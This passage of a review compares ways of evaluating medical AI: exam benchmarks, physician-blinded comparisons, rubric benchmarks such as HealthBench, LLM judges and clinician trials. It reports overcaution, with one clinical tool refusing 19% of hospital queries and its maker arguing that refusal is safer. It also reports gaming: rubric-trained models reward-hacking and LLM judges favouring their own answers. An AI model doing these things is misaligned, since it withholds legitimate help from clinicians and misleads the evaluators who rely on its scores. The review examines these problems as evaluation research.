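| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The five systems rank in the same order on MedQA and on the real queries, so rho is 1.0. On HealthBench the top two switch places, which gives a rho of 0.9 with MedQA. The match between MedQA and the real queries is the most direct evidence so far that an exam ranking can carry over to clinicians' own questions.

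The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the physicians' scores don't establish a full ranking of the five systems. They separate the systems into two tiers, with the general models above the clinical tools and Google, and no significant differences within a tier. Two rankings of five systems would match exactly by chance one time in 120, but the two tests clearly agree only that the same two systems came last, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

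The exam scores also poorly predicted the size of the differences. Claude answered only three more MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a gap of 0.6 points, but the physicians' ratings put the two in separate tiers. Gemini beat Claude by 7.2 points on MedQA but by a negligible 0.10 on the real queries. A buyer who saw only the exam scores would have grouped Claude with the clinical tools, well behind Gemini and GPT-5.2.

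### How far the physicians agreed

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports and the team's replies in a *Peer Review File*, which includes figures on how well the raters agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was low for the scores of individual answers, between 0.10 and 0.20. Vishwanath and colleagues point out that raters were within one point of each other 89–95% of the time, but this is easy to achieve on a four-point scale when the averages are all above 3.

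Yet each of the 12 physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. This can happen even when physicians disagree over single answers, because each scored about 25 answers from each system, and such disagreements largely cancel out in an average of 25. But if all the physicians prefer flowing prose to a dense summary of studies, averaging will not remove that preference, and it will affect every ranking.

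The systems differed most in clarity and least in correctness. OpenEvidence scored 2.84 for clarity. If the overall score is the plain average of the four ratings, it averaged 3.37 on the other three, so clarity accounts for a good part of its overall deficit. Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

The physicians' notes on low-scoring answers don't fully support that conclusion. After a reviewer asked for a breakdown, the team sorted 101 of these notes by type of error. OpenEvidence had four factual errors, about as many as GPT-5.2 and Claude, which had three each. But it omitted safety-critical information 12 times, compared with four times each for GPT-5.2 and Claude and twice for Gemini. These omissions are failures of content, even if everything in the answer is true.

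These counts are rough because notes were optional and one note could fall under several types. The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports that OpenEvidence had "52 flagged errors", but 52 is the number of labels, not the number of faulty answers. The physicians could also mark an answer as harmful or as containing made-up content, and the six systems did not differ significantly on these marks. With 100 queries, the study could easily have missed a difference in rare, serious harm.

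### Objections from the peer reviewers

Vishwanath and colleagues first submitted the paper with results from only MedQA and HealthBench. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only grader, and that an OpenAI model was among the top performers. The reviewer also thought the general models might have seen both public tests in training, and that five systems were too few to draw conclusions about general and clinical AI as groups. The journal's editor asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians.

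In response, the team added the 100 hospital queries, which had never been public, and stopped analysing the systems as two groups. It replaced the single HealthBench grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude. The reviewer replied that these three models were still grading a comparison that included them. The team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

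Another objection, with no easy remedy, is that the team accessed the two kinds of system differently. They queried the general models through programming interfaces, with web search switched on, but had to type every question by hand into the clinical tools' websites, which can add hidden instructions or shorten answers. The reviewer suggested matching the answers' length or format, but the team declined, arguing that layout is part of what clinicians get from a product. That is sensible for a buyer comparing products, but it means the study can't show whether the underlying models differ in medical ability.

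The dates of access may also have put the clinical tools at a disadvantage. The team used the general models in February 2026, OpenEvidence in September 2025 and February 2026, and UpToDate in November 2025 and February 2026. If the MedQA and HealthBench answers came from the earlier sessions, the team compared February's general models with the clinical tools as they were up to five months earlier. The team added the hospital queries only in the revision, so this problem probably doesn't affect them.

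### The companies' criticisms

OpenEvidence called on the journal to retract the paper and apologize. Kucharski lists three of its complaints: that other models had seen the benchmark questions and answers, that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style, and that the hospital queries were added only after reviewers had criticized the rest. As an example of the style problem, the company says one of its answers lost 20% for lacking a particular email header.

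The first two complaints are fair criticisms of MedQA and HealthBench, and the reviewers had made similar ones. Neither applies to the private hospital queries, where the clinical tools also did worse. The third describes peer review working as intended, and collecting data in response to a reviewer doesn't make the data worse.

OpenEvidence has also cited exam results when they were good. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the company later announced that its new model, Darwin, had answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly. The three rival models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%, or two to six wrong answers each. The company added that such tests don't account for the doctor using the tool. The newest models therefore don't show the nine-point spread that Vishwanath and colleagues found on MedQA.

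The company's most serious accusation is that the NYU researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports the company's claim that they had asked for access to its system to power an in-house product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules. It is not clear from the public record which account is right. The paper suggests that hospital-specific models may be the way forward, so readers have good reason to ask whether the team was building one. Spichak's article, dated 31 July 2026, mentions no correction or retraction.

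UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the hospital queries, against 1–3% for the general models and OpenEvidence. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer, argued that refusing a risky or underspecified question may be the safer behavior, and that the study had confused clinical quality with complete-sounding answers. Whether he is right depends on which 19 queries it refused. Refusing to recommend a drug without knowing the patient's kidney function could be wise, while refusing to draft a handout would be unhelpful. The team published only sample queries, so outsiders can't check.

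Wolters Kluwer also cited its own evaluation. Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026) reports that the evaluation used more than 1,600 queries and more than 15,000 criteria, and that the company's product gave clinically aligned information for 99.9% of the criteria assessed. The result needs outside confirmation because the company tested its own product. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room for a rival to score higher on the same test.

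Some of the strongest criticism came from the blogger galsapir (2026), who has no product to defend. In *what did they actually measure?*, galsapir notes that the significance tests for the two tiers rest on the 74 queries that all six systems answered. The one example printed in the paper is a request for a patient-friendly list of warning signs for back pain. Doctors mainly consult a reference tool to find the relevant guideline and see where it applies, and the physicians in the study did not judge citations. On this view, the study tested the clinical tools on work they weren't built for. The criticism is persuasive if many of the queries were requests for writing, but such requests are also part of what clinicians send.

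### A second study with a different winner

*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that three days after the paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about running a new comparison. Less than two weeks later, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) published the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*.

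They used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. The comparison included OpenEvidence and newer versions of two of the general models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all, 149 physicians in 36 states each saw pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty. They judged which answer was better on five counts, with "about equal" as an option. The main result for each system is its win difference:

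win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

On accuracy, for example, physicians comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and called the rest equal. The win difference for this pair is about 30 percentage points, while the table shows averages over all opponents.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Completeness | Verifiability |
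|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 | +30.9 | +26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −3.8 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −30.2 | −18.0 |

None of the researchers has a position at OpenEvidence, and Feng ran the statistics without knowing which system was which. But the company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the physicians and paid them. Of the 12,000 physicians it contacted, 1.2% completed the evaluation. Just over half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. Graders without accounts also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among account holders, so familiarity explains only part of the lead.

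GPT-5.5 came last partly because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. When its answer was the longer one, its accuracy difference rose from −23.2 to +2.1, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. OpenEvidence came out ahead whether its answer was longer or shorter.

One result suggests that physicians' overall impression of an answer influenced their separate ratings of it. The figures in the table come from physicians who saw the answers without citations, because citation style could reveal the product, yet OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality. Some answers may have named a guideline in the text, but physicians who liked an answer may also have assumed that its sources were good. In a second group, who saw the citations, OpenEvidence's lead on verifiability was 60 points, compared with 26 in the first group. Citations therefore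 seem to matter a great deal to doctors who can see them, which supports galsapir's complaint about the NYU study.

The physicians in this study didn't agree closely either. Kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five criteria and 0.09 on the fifth, verifiability.

### Why the two studies disagree

General models won on the NYU queries, which clinicians had typed into a GPT system, while OpenEvidence won on the questions clinicians had typed into OpenEvidence itself. Doctors probably send each product the questions they expect it to handle well. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence and takes a tricky case to a general model.

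Feng and colleagues also removed follow-up questions and requests for translation, documentation or summaries. Their results therefore don't cover letters and notes, which are a large part of what hospital staff want from these systems. Feng and colleagues print a random sample of 20 questions, none longer than 30 words. This casts doubt on Oermann's suggestion to Palmer that length was another difference, with the OpenEvidence queries far longer than the short NYU ones.

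The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led by 14.1 points on accuracy on the 187 HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues included. In the NYU study, it had scored more than 14 points below every general model on HealthBench. The samples were different and the systems had changed between the studies, but the method of judging may matter more. The NYU study used language models to check each answer against a list of criteria, while Feng and colleagues had specialists choose between two answers.

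Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers to the OpenEvidence queries as the physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but agreed much less about the order of the other systems. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings had an average Kendall's tau of −0.20 with the physicians' rankings. Combining the three models' judgments did not bring them into line with the physicians' either (−0.07). These values are imprecise because there were only four systems to rank, but they are a reason to give little weight to GPT-5.2's first place on HealthBench in the NYU study, where that model was one of the three judges.

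The second study largely undermines the perfect correlation between exams and practice found in the first. Physicians' accuracy ratings put OpenEvidence first and GPT last, with Claude and Gemini practically level. If the MedQA order from the NYU study (Gemini, GPT, Claude, OpenEvidence, from highest to lowest) still held for the versions that Feng and colleagues tested, rho would be −0.8, or −0.4 if Claude and Gemini traded places in the physicians' ratings. Nobody has measured MedQA scores for these exact versions, so neither figure is a proper estimate, but they show how much the perfect correlation depended on one set of queries and one way of judging.

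### Other tests on real cases

Later results on real cases are more favorable to the clinical tools. The NOHARM team published an update in July 2026, after OpenEvidence and three other companies gave it direct access to their systems. Palmer reports that the four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The differences among the four tools were not significant. The team had published sample cases and its grading rubric before it got this access, and had shown companies their results from an earlier test, which might have helped them prepare. UpToDate did not take part.

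*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares ten systems on standardized and real-world scenarios. The Chinese medical model Baichuan-M4 came first on the standardized scenarios and second on the real-world ones. The general models Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max fell from second and third on the standardized scenarios to seventh and ninth on the real-world ones. Even if the five systems with the least publicized results kept their relative order, the rank correlation (rho) between the two sets of scenarios would be at most about 0.36. OpenEvidence came seventh on the standardized scenarios and first on the real-world ones, so a hospital that based its shortlist on the standardized results would probably have left out the system that did best on real cases.

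## Open-ended benchmarks graded against physicians' criteria

Blinded comparisons take up a lot of clinicians' time, and researchers have to repeat them whenever companies release new models. Rubrics reduce the work of judging written answers. For each question, physicians list once what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and a language model then checks any number of answers against the list. These tests resemble clinicians' queries much more closely than MedQA does, but there is little evidence on whether their scores are a better guide to which model clinicians should use.

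### How a rubric produces a score

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, and the model must write the next reply in each. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. Most of the conversations are with members of the public, and about a quarter are with health professionals.

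Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something the answer shouldn't contain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained on rubrics, gives the usual formula:

score = points of all criteria that are true of the answer / total of the positive points

Suppose a doctor asks how to start treating a patient with HLH, and a model replies: "Start dexamethasone today and add etoposide. Once the fever has gone, you can stop the blood tests." The second sentence is dangerous, because blood tests can show that the disease is coming back. An invented rubric with three criteria would score the answer like this:

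| Criterion | Points | True of the answer? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends starting dexamethasone without delay | +7 | yes | +7 |
| Says to check kidney function before setting the etoposide dose | +5 | no | 0 |
| Says that blood tests can stop once the fever has gone | −4 | yes | −4 |

The score is (7 − 4) / (7 + 5) = 25%. If the model added a sentence about checking kidney function, the score would rise to (7 + 5 − 4) / 12 = 67%, even though the dangerous advice would remain. Because the points add up, an answer can make up for a serious mistake by meeting easier criteria.

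### HealthBench scores and clinicians' votes

OpenAI has published scores for seven of its own models on three versions of HealthBench. One version, HealthBench Hard, is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Another, HealthBench Consensus, uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
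| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 10.8% | 82.6% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3-mini | 37.8% | 4.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |

These models were far from saturating HealthBench. The model o1, which leads the Vals AI list for MedQA, scored 18 points below o3. But the models' ranking depends heavily on which criteria are used. The small open model gpt-oss-20b scored slightly above o1 on the full benchmark but nine points below it on the Consensus criteria. Spearman's rho between the two sets of scores is only 0.50.

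Three of these models also appear on MedArena. On HealthBench, o1 ranks first, o3-mini second and GPT-4o last, but the clinicians' votes on MedArena reverse that order. Three models are too few to prove much, and o1 and o3-mini were practically level on MedArena, though GPT-4o was clearly ahead of both. In the NYU study, HealthBench matched the physicians' ranking slightly less well than MedQA did. Neither comparison suggests that HealthBench predicts clinicians' judgments better than MedQA, which it was meant to improve on.

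### MedHELM's list of tasks

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes a benchmark suite based on clinicians' work instead of available questions. The team drew up 98 tasks, such as writing progress notes or generating billing codes, sorted them into categories and subcategories, and asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to check the list. The clinicians placed 96.7% of the subcategories under the intended category and rated the list's completeness 4.21 out of 5. After receiving 107 comments from the clinicians, the team expanded the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

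The current version of MedHELM has 37 datasets, 13 of them new, and the team keeps 14 private. At least 22 of the 37 are closed-ended, including MedQA and MedMCQA. For the 13 open-ended ones, a jury of three language models rates each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Unlike HealthBench, MedHELM has no separate rubric for each question.

The team tested nine models, all from 2024 and early 2025, and scaled the scores from 0 to 1.

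| Category | Datasets | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 12 | o3-mini, 0.77 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.63 |
| Patient communication | 8 | DeepSeek R1, 0.89 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.76 |
| Clinical notes | 6 | DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, 0.85 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.74 |
| Research assistance | 6 | o3-mini, 0.75 | Llama 3.3, 0.65 |
| Administration | 5 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, 0.63 | Llama 3.3, 0.53 |

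Different models lead in different categories, often by a small margin. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini scored 0.61 on administration, just behind the Claude models. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories contain a single dataset, so a hospital interested in one kind of task usually has to rely on one test of it.

MedHELM covers clinicians' work far better than an exam does, but its ranking of models is no closer to clinicians' votes on MedArena. Across the five models that MedHELM and MedArena share, the rank correlation (rho) with MedArena is −0.1 for MedHELM and 0.1 for MedQA. A close match was unlikely because MedArena users were mostly asking questions, while much of MedHELM tests notes, referrals and billing.

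### The benchmarks InclusionMed kept and dropped

The most recent attempt to choose among all these tests is *InclusionMed* (2026), which an open collaboration published in November. The team collected 388 candidate benchmarks and screened them for relevance, sound construction, access, added coverage, timeliness and ability to distinguish models. Eight made the shortlist. The team ran the same eight models on each, mixing flagship models with lighter ones, and dropped a benchmark for either of two reasons:

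- saturation, if the three best models all scored at least 85 out of 100
- limited discrimination, if the standard deviation of the eight scores was 4 points or less

Three sets of medical knowledge questions failed on saturation, and HealthBench failed on discrimination, meaning that its scores did not separate models well enough. The seven models in OpenAI's earlier table had HealthBench scores with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so scores have bunched together since then. They did so below the top of the scale, which shows that a benchmark can stop separating models long before any of them gets everything right.

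Four public benchmarks remained, and the team added a private one. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations with clinicians. The team ran each conversation eight times per model and graded the responses against physicians' criteria, with a correction for length. In PhysicianBench and CHI-Bench, a model works in simulated record and administrative systems and usually gets credit for a case only if it passes every check. The fourth has 22 computing tasks from medical research. In the private benchmark, models diagnose 312 hospital cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

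The average scores of 22 models across the five benchmarks ranged from 17.5 for Step 3.7 Flash to 49.1 for Gemini 4 Argon. Each benchmark counts equally, so one of the 22 computing tasks affects a model's average as much as 24 of the clinicians' conversations.

A single ranking hides large differences between a model's abilities. GPT-6 Luna came eighth in reasoning but twentieth in agency, the collaboration's term for performing actions and producing finished work. The rank correlation (rho) between reasoning and agency is about 0.65 across all 22 models. Among the five best at reasoning, the order is almost reversed (rho = −0.9). Five models chosen for their high scores are weak evidence, but the strongest models also changed places in *Medmarks*. A single ranking can still hide such differences when the questions are open-ended rather than closed.

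On HealthBench Professional, the ten highest-ranked models all scored better on patient communication than on clinical decision-making, with medians of 69.1 and 55.5. The two groups of cases have different rubrics and one group could be easier, so the gap may not mean that the models communicate better than they decide. Patient communication also accounts for only 32 of the collection's 1,034 tasks.

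Criteria on gathering and clarifying information had the lowest median pass rate of eight types, 66.1%, and were the weakest type for seven of the ten models. An exam item can't test whether a model would ask for missing details, so the open-ended test measures a relevant skill that MedQA does not.

### How well language models judge

Nearly all these scores depend on LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 7 studies that used them on clinical material in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

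OpenAI checked HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed the 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for this check. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55–75% of the time, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and a typical case had two graders. Since 77% of the judgments were "met", two physicians answering "met" at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The physicians' agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36, similar to the low values in the blinded comparisons.

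Matching physicians' agreement with one another is a low bar for an automated grader when they agree so little. The MedHELM team had 20 clinicians rate 56 answers and measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. The jury of models reached 0.47 with the clinicians, who reached 0.43 with one another, and the team concludes that the jury beat the clinicians' own agreement. But BERTScore also beat it, at 0.44, even though it only measures how similar an answer's wording is to a reference text and doesn't assess whether a treatment plan is safe.

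A judge can also be reliable on one task and poor on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared judges with physicians on five sets of cases, and no unmodified model matched the physicians' agreement with one another on all five. GPT-5 gave the highest scores of three leading judges on one set, but on another its scores were 15 points below the physicians'. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several judges helped little.

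A judge that is equally harsh to every model doesn't change their ranking. Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIC*, found that three judges from different developers ranked models almost identically on open-ended health questions (rho of at least 0.98). This suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but all three could favor qualities in an answer that clinicians don't. In the study by Feng and colleagues, three leading models together failed to reproduce the physicians' ranking.

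### Judges that prefer their own answers

Some bias does change rankings. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer the 620 clinicians' questions from that study and then rank all eight answers to each. For every answer they calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Comparing the ranks that different models gave the same answer controls for differences in answer quality. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was 2.94 places. As the only judge, it would have given its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other seven models gave them an average rank of 4.7.

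This bias appeared even though the names of the models that wrote the answers were hidden, and showing the names slightly reduced it. Removing the rubric made no clear difference. The models were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Using a panel of judges reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with all eight judges counted, but would have come fifth with each model's vote on its own answers left out. The team has not finished its physician review, so it isn't known which judges agreed most closely with doctors.

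*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* found no systematic self-preference on four sets of cases. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a small Gemma model overrated its own answers on HealthBench by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. The bias seems to depend on the judge and the task, so it needs to be checked on each benchmark.

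OpenAI built HealthBench, supplies its judge and ranks its own models on it. InclusionMed is independent, but both of its reasoning benchmarks use an OpenAI model as the judge. One of these judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also among the models tested. OpenAI's four models all rank much higher in reasoning than in agency, where programs do part of the checking. The two best came first and second in reasoning but eighth and ninth in agency. OpenAI's models may be weaker at carrying out tasks, or the judges may have favored them in reasoning. Regrading the reasoning answers with another company's model would help distinguish between these explanations.

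### Longer answers score higher

A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, researchers told two models to be concise, to answer as usual or to give detail. The median length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers rose from about 500 characters with the concise instruction to 1,900 with the detailed one, and its rubric score rose too. Qwen3.8-Max showed the same pattern. Some of the added text was surely useful, so the gain isn't all artificial, but the instructions raised the scores without changing what the models knew.

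Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, so correcting for length can reorder models. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that such a correction changed the position of KMed-31B, a medical model, relative to two leading models on HealthBench Hard. After the correction, KMed-31B scored 25.3, behind Claude Opus 5 at 32.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.2. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

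Clinicians write much shorter answers than models do. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. An answer as short as the experts' would probably score badly on a rubric with 11 criteria, even if it were exactly what a colleague needed between patients. The MedHELM team similarly criticizes HealthBench for rewarding exhaustive, risk-averse replies.

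### Whose criteria count

An exam key usually rests on an established answer, but a rubric also reflects its author's judgment about what matters most. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's developers give no transparent reason for each criterion's points and no formal link to medical evidence. OpenAI describes only the Consensus criteria as validated by two or more physicians, which suggests that many of the others reflect one doctor's view. If another hematologist gave kidney function 9 points instead of 5 in the HLH example, the short answer's score would fall from 25% to 19%.

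Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree when grading an answer, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Benchmark developers could reduce disagreement by filling in the missing details, but this would make the questions more like exam vignettes and less like what clinicians type.

### Training a model on the rubric

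Developers also use rubrics to train models, with the score as the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small Qwen model this way and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria that were not used in training. On the criteria written for each conversation, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On the physicians' consensus criteria, which cover decisions such as clearly sending an emergency to hospital, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model's MedQA score fell by less than three points, so an exam would hardly have shown this decline.

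The trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters in reply to a message that said only "My baby has a fever", and it failed both consensus criteria. Cutting the answers by 42% didn't help, so length was not the whole problem. A model can get as much credit for reminding a patient to drink water as for correctly deciding how urgent the case is, and the reminder is much easier to learn. When the researchers grouped the criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group, the model recovered about a third of the loss.

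In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal with another small model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but judges from the same three companies preferred the original on 78.4% when they had no rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include, with such criteria carrying 76% of the weight in HealthBench, and it is hard to list every way an answer could be wrong.

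Both studies used language models as judges, with the faults described above, and both trained small models directly on rubrics. They show that benchmark-specific performance is not limited to multiple choice, and that rubric scores can rise while answers get worse. Neither study shows that a leading model has been tuned directly on rubrics.

### Cost and repeatability

Closed question sets remain far cheaper to build and grade. *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that HealthBench's 262 physicians contributed over 11 months, and a judge must grade thousands of answers from every new model. The MedHELM team estimates that its full suite costs at most $805 to $1,850 per model. A hospital comparing three models could afford that, but a research group that wants to test every new release might not be able to.

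Rubric scores are also harder to reproduce. In the EPFL experiments, changing the judge lowered Gemma 3's HealthBench score by almost 12 points. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the judge and its settings match. The company that provides the judge may also withdraw it. Of InclusionMed's 388 candidates, only 104 came with enough material for outsiders to run them directly.

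Human grading avoids the faults of LLM judges but limits the number of questions. In *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), a surgeon graded seven systems on 32 difficult real cases, mostly in orthopedics, and 19 physicians reviewed every grade. The best system passed eight cases and the worst passed five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Six of the patients appeared in both a multiple-choice and a free-text version, which gave 42 pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs the system passed only one version, and in ten of those it was the free-text one. A single spine case accounted for six of the 16, and each system answered only once, so some of the other differences may be ordinary variation between runs. But neither format was consistently easier, and passing the multiple-choice version was poor evidence that the system would give acceptable advice about the same patient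 in its own words.

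## Trials of clinicians working with models

A good answer helps a patient only if the clinician asks the right question and acts on the reply. Rubrics and blinded comparisons don't test these steps because graders judge finished answers. In a trial, researchers have some clinicians work with a model and others without it, then compare the clinicians' decisions or their patients' health.

### Two trials with GPT-4

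The best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), is already three years old. It gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as UpToDate and Google, and a random half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians wrote three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The graders didn't know who had used GPT-4.

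The clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. When the researchers themselves gave GPT-4 the same cases, its median score was 92%.

The group's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), covered management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment. It gave 92 physicians five cases that unfolded in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. The preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), explains that the rubrics credited every answer that an expert panel thought reasonable, so a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail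 and doesn't mean poor care.

Physicians using GPT-4 wrote longer answers, which tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the difference to 3.7 points. The rubrics also had no penalty for wrong answers. In a separate analysis, 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it were rated as potentially causing severe harm. GPT-4 apparently helped physicians think of more good actions but did not make dangerous ones less common.

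A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists both trials and a study by McDuff and colleagues, in which 20 doctors worked on published cases with a medical version of Google's PaLM 2. The last column below shows the doctors' gain divided by the model's lead over unaided doctors.

| Task | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone | Share of the lead gained |
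|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Goh, 2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management (Goh, 2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Ten possible diagnoses (McDuff, 2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

These shares are very imprecise, but the first two rows suggest that a model's benefit can depend heavily on the task and how researchers score it.

### Why a strong model may not help its user

In the diagnosis trial, the researchers pasted each complete case into GPT-4 with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The physicians chose what to type, and 14 of the 50 had used such a model at most once before. A doctor who is convinced a patient has HLH may ask only how to treat it. If the doctor is wrong, the model's diagnostic skill is of little use unless its answer casts doubt on the diagnosis.

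Doctors may also leave out facts that the model needs. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* used interviews and chat logs to describe how physicians enter cases. Some pasted in the whole case, and others typed a few words, as they would into a search engine. No approach was associated with higher scores, which is evidence against missing information as the main explanation. However, physicians chose their own approach, and those who pasted in everything may have found the case hardest.

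A doctor can also disbelieve a model's correct answer. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, quotes one trainee who uses models to look for missed diagnoses: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." This caution is sensible when the advice is bad, but it also leads doctors to reject some good advice.

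The diagnosis trial can't show which of these explanations is correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not measure why physicians failed to match the model. A less worrying explanation is that GPT-4 completed every part of the answer form, while physicians spent only about nine minutes on a case. A doctor who agreed with GPT-4 but wrote down less of its reasoning would have lost points without treating a patient any worse.

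### When doctors believe a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded how 46 physicians responded to right and wrong advice. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions from a pool taken almost entirely from MedMCQA and MedQA. After answering alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that runs on the open model Llama-4 Scout and cites medical texts. They judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

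Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their behavior depended strongly on what they thought of the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
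| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

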